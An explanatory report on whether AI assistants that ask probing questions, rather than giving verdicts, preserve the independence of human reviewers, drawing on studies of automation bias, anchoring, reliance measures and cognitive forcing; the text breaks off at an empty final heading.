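# Question-asking AI assistance and the independence of human reviewers

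## What is question-asking assistance, and what makes a reviewer's judgment independent?

In question-asking assistance, an AI assistant helps a person review another AI system's work by examining it and asking questions about it. The assistant leaves the answers to the reviewer, who must accept or reject the work. Many assistants instead say whether the work is right, usually with reasons. A reviewer who relies on a wrong verdict will tend to be wrong as well, and the review then adds nothing. Few experiments have directly tested whether asking questions avoids this problem.

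Suppose a chatbot has written that the Sydney Harbour Bridge, when it opened in 1932, was the longest steel arch bridge in the world. The sentence is plausible but false, because the Bayonne Bridge, near New York, had opened four months earlier with a slightly longer span. A reviewer who knows neither bridge must mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recruited raters online to do this kind of work on single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model. They also built an assistant that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned from them and gave a rating with a confidence score. They hid different parts of this output from different groups, so that some raters saw very little of it and others saw nearly all of it.

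### Forms of help

The table orders the possible forms of help by how much they tell the reviewer of the bridge sentence.

| Form of help | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The sentence alone |
| General prompt to reflect | "Before you decide, how sure are you?" |
| Probing question | "How could you find out which steel arch had the longest span in 1932?" |
| Evidence only | A web page that lists large arch bridges with their spans and opening dates |
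| Critique | "The sentence overlooks a longer bridge that opened in 1931." |
| Verdict | "Inaccurate." |
| Verdict with reasons | "Inaccurate: the Bayonne Bridge opened in 1931 and has a longer span." |

A probing question sends the reviewer to check something without stating the answer. The order is rough, and neighbouring forms overlap. A critique can be more informative than a bare verdict, because the reviewer can look up the longer bridge but can only accept or reject the word "inaccurate". "Wasn't the Bayonne Bridge longer?" is a critique phrased as a question. It is a leading question, one whose wording or choice of target suggests an answer. Even the neutral question in the table steers the reviewer towards the span and away from the date.

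Researchers' names for their tools do not always match these forms. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) studied "provocations", short texts attached to an AI's suggestions to make people think critically about them. The idea comes from the critical questions that teachers ask, but the team worded its provocations as plain warnings about risks and limitations. On the scale above they are critiques, so evidence about them is only indirect evidence about questions. The Google DeepMind experiments also give only indirect evidence about questions, because their assistance ranged from no help to a reasoned verdict and never asked the rater a question.

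### How people go wrong with help

Anchoring happens when a first value or opinion pulls a later judgment toward it. For example, a reviewer who has just seen a colleague's 8 out of 10 might give a 7 to an essay they would otherwise have given a 5. AI judges can be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight language models rate texts with information about earlier ratings attached, and concluded that prior scores compromise the independence of the evaluation.

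Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's signals instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both. It asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag it and flagged a harmless drug instead, they missed it in 78%. The false alert led them to withhold the harmless drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts. The students could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to double-check every alert against it. Omission errors matter for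 questions too, because a reviewer whom the assistant asks about one passage may assume that the others have no problems.

Over-reliance means doing worse with an assistant than one would unaided on cases where the assistant is wrong, as when a rater who would have rejected the bridge sentence accepts it because the assistant marked it accurate. The comparison with unaided work matters because someone who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance from trust because it is a behavior rather than a feeling. A person short of time may follow a system without trusting it much.

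Some over-reliance can also be acceptable if the assistance helps more than it harms. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined the review of rulings that courts make when a defendant never responds. It counted the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. Most of the legal requirements had a few such cases, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

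Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person answers wrongly although the assistant is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions about long texts appeared to override correct suggestions because they had already formed a strong opinion on a first reading. The term fits awkwardly when the assistant only asks questions, because the reviewer has no answer to rely on. A wrong judgment may then only mean that the question was too weak a hint.

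### Independence as a property of errors

It is tempting to treat independence as a trait of a person, like stubbornness. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, defines it instead as a property of a pair, using a model from older research on software failures. Let b be the chance that a builder makes a mistake in a given case, and t the chance that a checker misses it. Both vary from case to case. If nothing else links the two, the share of cases in which a mistake gets past both is

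P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. With a covariance of zero, the checker's weak spots have nothing to do with the builder's. When it is positive, the checker tends to fail exactly where the builder does, and more mistakes escape than the two separate error rates would suggest.

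The same reasoning applies to an assistant and a reviewer. In an example with invented figures, an assistant checks 1,000 false sentences and wrongly passes 200 of them. A reviewer working without it misses 30% of false sentences, whether or not the assistant would have caught them, so 60 sentences get past both. If the reviewer reads the assistant's verdict first, the reviewer misses only 5% of the 800 sentences that the assistant flags, or 40, but 80% of the 200 that it passes, or 160. The reviewer's own misses fall from 300 to 200, but if the organisation blocks every sentence that either of them rejects, the number of false sentences that get through rises from 60 to 160. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict. In the example, this ratio rises from 1 to 4.

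A ratio above 1 does not prove that one party influenced the other, since some cases are hard for everybody. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs, written separately from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The useful definition for a reviewer is therefore causal. A judgment is independent if the assistant's errors do not make errors in that judgment more likely. To test this, researchers can give the same items to reviewers with and without help and compare their errors on the items where the assistant was wrong. By this standard, help does not reduce independence if it improves judgment where the assistant is right and changes nothing where it is wrong.

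Independence is also different from disagreement. Two reviewers who each judge 95% of sentences correctly, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 90% of them. A reviewer who contradicted every verdict the assistant gave would not be independent, because the assistant's verdicts would still determine every answer.

A reviewer can have help and still judge independently. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), researchers accept that people who never see the AI's scores avoid anchoring, but object that this leaves the expert with no support. In their method, human experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and the AI only searches the answers for it. This reduces the experts' work while leaving the judgment to them, which is roughly what advocates of probing questions want.

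Reviewers' feeling of being in control is a poor guide to whether their judgment is independent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. In the hardest condition, the code passed the automatic checks despite its defect, though the instructions had explained that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and seeing their first-round results did not noticeably make their confidence more accurate. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when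 they had not. The study had no separate assistant, so it bears only indirectly on question-asking, but the passed checks worked much like an assistant's verdict that the code was correct.

### Why add a person to an AI checker?

People still review much AI-written work, most visibly in software. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, published in late 2026, AI writes 65% of the code that developers commit, and 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. Sonar sells tools for verifying code and an AI review company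 sponsored the second survey, so both companies had a commercial interest in reporting that review is a bottleneck.

People can improve the accuracy of checking even when an AI is the better checker overall. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI rater was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human raters 71.3%. When Jain and colleagues sent only those sentences to the human raters and kept the AI's ratings for the rest, accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The human raters improved the result because they made different mistakes from the AI.

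A second AI could in principle do the same job, and Ghanem concedes that independence need not come from a human. Models from different companies help, and so do conventional tools, such as program analysers, that share nothing with a language model. But a second language model may miss the same errors as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured the overlap in models' mistakes and found that it grows as the models become more capable. A human reviewer learned about the world in a different way and probably makes different mistakes. The organisation employs a human reviewer for that difference, which can be lost if the reviewer reads the AI's verdict before looking at the work.

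### Who asks whom

"AI that asks questions" can mean three different arrangements. In the first, the assistant asks the person making the judgment a probing question. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking a doctor whether the same treatment would be right if the patient were five years older. The question succeeds if the doctor thinks about age and then keeps or changes the decision, and the software does not need a reply.

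Clarifying questions gather information for the AI's next output. A chatbot that asks whether a report is for experts or beginners uses the answer to write the report, but the question doesn't improve anyone's judgment of the finished text. Such exchanges may even discourage scrutiny, since Ibrahim and colleagues list follow-up questions among the human-like habits that can make a language model seem more competent and trustworthy.

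Reviewers can also question the AI, as the programmers in the Python study could when they wanted the agent to explain its code. The reviewer then has the advantage of choosing what to examine, but the AI responds with an answer, which may well be a verdict. This report covers only probing questions that the AI asks the reviewer.

### From Socrates to tools for thought

Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, traces question-asking assistance to two sides of Socrates' practice. Elenchus tests a claim through questions that bring out its contradictions. Maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, uses questions to help another person's own ideas emerge. A reviewer's assistant mostly needs elenchus. Rossi also warns that an AI's questions, like Socrates', would steer people in a particular direction, and that people may find this harder to notice in a question than in a statement.

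Education researchers brought the method to software in the 1980s. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) cites Gavriel Salomon's finding that pupils made lasting gains in reading comprehension when a program periodically asked them questions, such as what image they had formed from a text. Research on decision support grew out of accidents and errors with automation in fields such as aviation. It borrowed a design from the study of human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Studies with an AI as the advisor multiplied around 2020. Their usual remedies were explanations and, later, cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the advice. Questions remained rare, though in 2023 Danry and colleagues tested explanations reworded as questions.

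Sarkar's essay joined the two lines. It argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant, criticising the user's work and asking what assumptions it rests on and which perspectives it leaves out. Sarkar calls such a system a tool of thought, a phrase that the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson had used for notation. Researchers now hold workshops on "tools for thought", and Fischer and colleagues presented their work at one in April 2026. Their prototype, for treating chronic back pain, shows the doctor a question next to the software's predictions of how well each treatment would work.

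This tradition's aims affect what its evidence can show. Sarkar's opening example is a request to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy, where the concept of an error hardly applies. Fischer and colleagues hold that researchers should judge such tools by how people reach a decision, for instance whether they considered alternatives, as well as by whether the decision was correct. That is reasonable for a doctor and a patient weighing surgery against physiotherapy. But the reviewer of the bridge sentence has a mistake to catch, and could think harder about the sentence, consider several alternatives and still miss the mistake.

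## How strongly does an AI verdict pull human judgment, and how is the pull measured?

An AI's verdict pulls a reviewer's judgment if the reviewer would have judged differently without it. Researchers can't observe the same reviewer's first judgment of an item both with and without the verdict, so they have to estimate the one they don't see. Some ask reviewers for an answer, show them the AI's verdict and ask again. Others show the verdict to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. Asking twice is more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them asked twice.

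### Measures of the pull

For numerical judgments, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A reviewer who would have given an essay 5 out of 10, but settled on 7 after seeing a colleague's 8, moved two of the three points towards the colleague, a weight of 0.67. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. In another study they cite, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of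 about 0.54.

The weight of advice formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it gives extreme values when the two are very close. Researchers often clip results to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strong the effect is. An alternative divides the distance moved, |F − I|, by the sum of |F − I| and |F − A|. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. Someone who starts at 5, receives advice of 8 and changes their estimate to 2 has a weight of advice of −1, yet scores 0.33 on the alternative, the same as someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice. Neither formula includes the right answer, so a person with a weight of 1 may have adopted advice that was correct or badly wrong.

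For judgments with a right and a wrong answer, researchers can count the people who give up a right answer for wrong advice:

switch share = right answers changed to match wrong advice / right answers that met wrong advice

Some studies report much smaller numbers for the same behaviour because they divide by every case in which the person and the AI disagreed, or by every case in the experiment. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review used a looser "switch fraction", which counts any change towards the AI's answer, right or wrong. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of final decisions, but a reviewer who copies a fairly good AI can score the same as one who ignores the AI and is fairly good alone.

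Even a properly defined switch share covers only half of the problem, because a person who never listens to the AI gets a perfect score of zero. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of ratios:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / right answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / wrong answers that met right advice

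Both ratios run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. In a yes-or-no task, relative self-reliance is 1 minus the switch share. Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, using reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. The other ratio makes this doubtful. Participants switched to right advice in 30% of the cases where they could have and to wrong advice in 28%, so they seem to have changed their minds about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, a modest sign that they could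 tell the two apart.

The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples apparently made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Reporting only one ratio would have made the examples look like a success or a failure, depending on the ratio.

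Both ratios leave out every case in which the person's first answer agrees with the AI's. If a reviewer is inclined to pass the false sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the assistant passes it too, the case is not counted, although the assistant's verdict may have stopped the reviewer from looking further. The ratios also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Most reviewers at work never do this, and committing to an answer may make people more inclined to defend it.

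### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that accuracy mixes together: how well a reviewer can tell faulty work from sound work, and how ready the reviewer is to reject anything at all. Let h be the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects and f the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

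sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

response bias: c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The reviewer leans towards accepting if c is positive and towards rejecting if c is negative.

In an invented example, a reviewer working alone rejects 70% of false sentences and 20% of accurate ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.37 and a response criterion (c) of 0.16. When an assistant has marked the same sentences "accurate", the reviewer rejects only 50% of the false ones and 9% of the accurate ones. Sensitivity is then 1.34, so the reviewer still tells false sentences from accurate ones about as well as before. The criterion has risen to 0.67, which means the reviewer now needs more evidence before rejecting a sentence.

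Such a shift can be justified. If the assistant is usually right, few of the sentences it passes are false, so a reviewer should require stronger evidence before rejecting one. Signal detection analysis can reveal that the threshold moved, but not whether it moved too far. It also requires both sound and faulty items, and its standard formulas assume that the evidence for both kinds follows bell curves of equal width. Overall d′ can rise while independence falls, because a reviewer who copies a good assistant will discriminate well but repeat all of its errors.

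### How large the pull is

Following AI advice is often sensible, which makes it hard to say when people follow it too much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by using advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that a language model trained mostly on text would probably make up, and used answers from Step 3.5 Flash as the advice. Participants could always decline to answer.

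Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. None of the measures described above would detect this change, because they all require the person to give an answer. For a reviewer, the change may matter as much as a wrong answer, since saying "I don't know" sends a difficult case to someone better qualified.

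Participants with access to the AI were also much less accurate. Where they had no money at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, they averaged 75.9, compared with 29.6 without AI. The researchers did not collect first answers, so there is no direct way to calculate a switch share, but random assignment allows a rough estimate. The drop from 27.5% to 9.2% implies that people with the AI got wrong at least about two thirds of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

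Financial incentives helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI less often in the two experiments where doing so was optional, and answered more accurately in all three. The same rough calculation for these groups gives a loss of at least 40 to 50% of the right answers. They still declined far less often than people without AI (8% of the time instead of 41% in one experiment). The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the incentive's effect on declining, but found no significant evidence of this.

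These results come from an extreme case. The participants mostly had weak memories to compare with a fluent answer, and the AI was wrong far more often than any assistant an organisation would knowingly use. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people saw the images again, with a real AI's estimate and some explanation of that estimate. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on others. When the experts had unlimited time, its help reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

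The effect on decisions was less favourable. A genetic test that reads tumour DNA directly needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the team also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert's estimate moved across the threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a right answer wrong in 38. The paper reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But that rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. It must have been higher among the cases where an expert with a right answer received wrong advice. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no group repeated the task without AI to measure how often experts change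 their answers after two weeks anyway.

To estimate the anchoring effect, the team calculated how well the experts' first estimates and the AI's predictions each accounted for the final estimates. The first estimates received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44. When the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, its weight was still 0.30. These weights may somewhat overstate the anchoring effect, because a competent expert and a competent AI both come close to the true percentage, so their estimates would be similar even if the expert never saw the AI's.

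The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The reversals seemed to be worse under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but 19 cases on each side are too few for a firm conclusion. Across all images, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Time pressure may work differently in a clinic, where it comes from a pile of waiting cases rather than a clock on each one.

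More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The 0-to-1 version of the weight of advice averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. That implies a difference of 0.18 between people with under five years in the field and those with over 15, though only two participants were in the least experienced group. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine is reassuring.

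*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) falls between these results. It compared a single overall recommendation with advice broken down by type of input, each with and without written explanations. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it about 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. All of these experiments tested direct advice, so they show the pull a reviewer might avoid by not seeing a verdict, but not whether a question would also pull the reviewer's judgment.

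### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

Rosbach and colleagues summarise older reviews of automation bias, which identify inexperience, heavy mental load, trust in the system and interface design as likely influences. One review suggests that the difficulty of checking the machine's output may itself affect the bias. Some studies find that people rely on automation more under time pressure, while others find that they rely on it less.

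Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments on what helps people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Second opinions helped, as did interface steps that made people think first. People did worse at this when tasks were harder. Showing people the AI's uncertainty, or explaining its output through examples or influential features, had no clear effect overall. They also stress that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong, so someone will read an AI's draft of an email to their boss more carefully than its guess about the mood of a tweet. The payments in the film experiments had a similar effect.

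The effect of expertise is less clear. It made the pathologists rely less on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced people may also neglect good advice. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance less appropriate, though they base this on a single experiment. Most of the research cannot settle the question because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

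Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say evidence has accumulated that people working with generative AI show automation bias. They list possible remedies, several borrowed from older kinds of automation: holding people accountable for their decisions, varying their tasks to keep them engaged, and running "reliance drills" to find out whether employees depend on the AI too much. They caution that how well AI literacy training works depends heavily on the task and the users. People often delegate to an AI because it is convenient, and will resist measures that remove that convenience.

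Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this wording weak. Awareness alone may not be enough, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment were told to double-check every alert and most still acted on the false one.

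### When a verdict costs more than it gains

A strong pull can still do more good than harm if the AI is usually right. But in a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that human-AI pairs performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. A pair can miss this demanding standard and still do better than the unaided person. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by the same standard, and their hotel-review participants did not meet it.

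Whether an organisation should use an AI checker that gives verdicts or one that asks questions depends largely on how much the checker misses. In an invented example, a piece of software contains 100 defects, the checker misses a share m of them, and a human reviewer makes the final decision on every item. If the checker gives verdicts, the reviewer misses 5% of the defects it caught and 70% of those it missed. If the checker asks questions, the reviewer does more of the work and misses 15% of the defects it caught, but also looks more carefully at the rest and misses only 30% of those it missed.

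When the checker misses 20% of defects (m = 20%), reviewers who see its verdicts let through 4 of the 80 defects it caught and 14 of the 20 it missed. Reviewers who see questions instead let through 12 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Both groups miss 18 in total. If these rates hold, verdicts lead to fewer missed defects when m is below 20%, and questions do when m is above it.

| Share of defects the checker misses (m) | Defects let through with verdicts | Defects let through with questions |
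|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.25 | 15.75 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 18 | 18 |
| 30% | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| 40% | 31 | 21 |

For each additional defect that the checker misses, reviewers find 0.65 fewer defects when given verdicts and 0.15 fewer when given questions. Verdicts lead to better results when the checker is good, but a poor checker does less harm when reviewers are given questions.

To find the break-even point in general, let x be the share of defects that the reviewer misses among those the checker caught, and y the share among those the checker missed. Subscripts V and Q stand for verdicts and questions. The shares of all defects that get through are

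with verdicts: x_V (1 − m) + y_V m

with questions: x_Q (1 − m) + y_Q m

Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m* = (x_Q − x_V) / [(x_Q − x_V) + (y_V − y_Q)]

Verdicts outperform questions by x_Q − x_V when the checker is right, here 10 percentage points, and underperform them by y_V − y_Q when it is wrong, here 40 points. The break-even miss rate is therefore m* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 20%. The formula applies only if both differences are positive. If questions helped as much as verdicts on the defects the checker caught, they would be better at any m above zero. If they were no better than verdicts on the defects it missed, verdicts would be better at any m below 100%.

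Published ratios give some idea of whether a y_V of 70% is plausible. Suppose the reviewer working alone would miss 30% of the defects that the checker overlooks, and never changes an answer that the checker confirms. Then

y_V = 0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − relative self-reliance)

and a y_V of 70% corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 43%. The hotel-review participants managed 72%, which would lower y_V to about 50% and raise the break-even point to 33%. The film experiments without payment imply at most about one third, which would lower the break-even point to about 18%. The figures for questions remain pure assumption.

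The share of existing defects that the checker misses, m, is easy to misjudge because it can be large even when the checker is nearly always right. If 50 of 1,000 code changes are defective, and a checker misses 25 of them but makes no other mistakes, it is 97.5% accurate and its m is 50%. If the defects it misses do twice as much damage as the others, the loss from verdicts counts double and the break-even point in the example falls from 20% to 11%.

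The calculation also assumes that the reviewer makes the final decision. If the organisation blocks everything that either the checker or the reviewer rejects, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 false sentences, verdicts lose their advantage. At m = 20%, 14 defects then get through with verdicts and 6 with questions. This rule also blocks sound work whenever the checker raises a false alarm, which the example does not count.

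## Is it the question that helps, or the absence of a verdict?

When an assistant replaces its verdict with a question, the reviewer gains a question but also loses an answer to rely on. If reviewers then catch more of the errors that the assistant missed, the question may be the reason, or a silent assistant might have done just as well. Silence takes no work to build and can't mislead anyone, so a question is worth asking only if it helps more than silence does. Nearly all the relevant evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on delayed advice, explanations and sources.

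### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that a question gives the reviewer no verdict to anchor on. For example, the reviewer never sees the word "accurate" beside the sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. If this explanation is right, the wording of the question doesn't matter, and showing the reviewer nothing would protect their independence equally well.

People may also reason more when they have to produce an answer themselves. They can accept a verdict with one click, but answering "How could you find out which steel arch had the longest span in 1932?" takes at least a moment's thought. If so, any question that requires a response should help, even a general one such as "Before you decide, how sure are you?"

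A third possibility is that the question brings an alternative to mind. Someone judging a claim tends to think of reasons it is true, but the question about steel arches makes the reviewer imagine a longer arch. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". The effect needs a specific question, but it should work even when a verdict is already on screen.

Finally, a question may make it easier to do a check the reviewer would otherwise skip. The reviewer may be willing to check the sentence but not know which part is doubtful or where to look. If the question helps by saving that effort, then showing the evidence on the screen should help at least as much, because it saves more effort.

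The table shows how a probing question should perform if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Why questions help | Compared with silence | Compared with a general prompt | Compared with evidence only | Added to a visible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict pulls the reviewer | Same | Same | Same | No help |
| The reviewer must produce an answer | Better | Same | Better | Little help |
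| An alternative comes to mind | Better | Better | Better | Helps |
| A check becomes cheaper | Better | Better | Same or worse | Helps |

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test these predictions by giving the same items to five groups of reviewers. One group would see the assistant's verdict, one a general prompt, one a probing question, one only the evidence, and one nothing. A sixth group would see both a verdict and a question, to test the predictions in the last column. The assistant would analyse each item once beforehand, and its verdict, question and evidence would all come from that analysis. The items would need to include both sound and faulty work, and the assistant would need to have read some of each correctly and misread some of each.

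The items that the assistant misreads matter most for this question. Suppose a sentence gives the right opening date for the bridge but the wrong span, and the assistant doubts only the date. It asks "When did the bridge open?", and the reviewer confirms that it was 1932 and accepts the false sentence with more confidence than before. If questions help only by withholding a verdict, a misdirected question should do no more harm than silence. If they help by directing attention, a misdirected question could make reviewers miss more errors than they would alone, and their judgment would then no longer be independent of the assistant's mistakes.

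Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of faulty items with a general prompt and 25% with a probing question. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 1,250 judgments of faulty items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each reviewer judged several items.

### Removing or delaying the verdict

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative make doctors reconsider a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the worst ingredient and suggested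 replacing a harmless one.

Each participant tried two versions of the task. Some versions had no AI, and some showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others added a forcing step, which made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to revise. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

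| Version | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The break-even formula used earlier to compare verdicts with questions shows why. With these figures, a forcing step beats an immediate suggestion only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, and here it was wrong 25% of the time. Showing no suggestion would beat an immediate one only if the AI were wrong more than about 44% of the time.

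When the AI was wrong, people did best if they never saw its answer. That fits the first explanation, but the experiment can't isolate it, because every forcing step both hid the suggestion for a while and gave people time to think. The three steps also did not differ significantly from one another.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex. When a suggestion was wrong, people tended to do better with the versions they liked and trusted less. An organisation that chose its review tools by user ratings might therefore pick one that does little to stop reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions.

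The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among the half of participants with higher scores, forcing raised the share who got the whole swap right despite wrong advice from 2% to 11%. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier measure, finding the ingredient to remove, the two halves improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the other. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites this study as evidence that prompts to reflect work better for some users than for others, but the two measures together support that claim less strongly than the citation suggests.

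A more recent experiment varied only the order of information. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people for their opinions of four products sold on Amazon. Participants first read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reverse. On a five-point scale, the summary moved opinions about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came first and about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had a similar effect in either position.

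Participants often failed to notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their opinions more. The experiment measured opinions, not accuracy. Anchoring also may not explain the whole difference, because a summary may add less once people have read some reviews. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer who has to see an AI's conclusion should look at the underlying material first.

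Most studies ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Answering first forces people to form their own judgment, so these studies may underestimate how strongly a verdict influences someone who sees it immediately.

### Having to work out the answer

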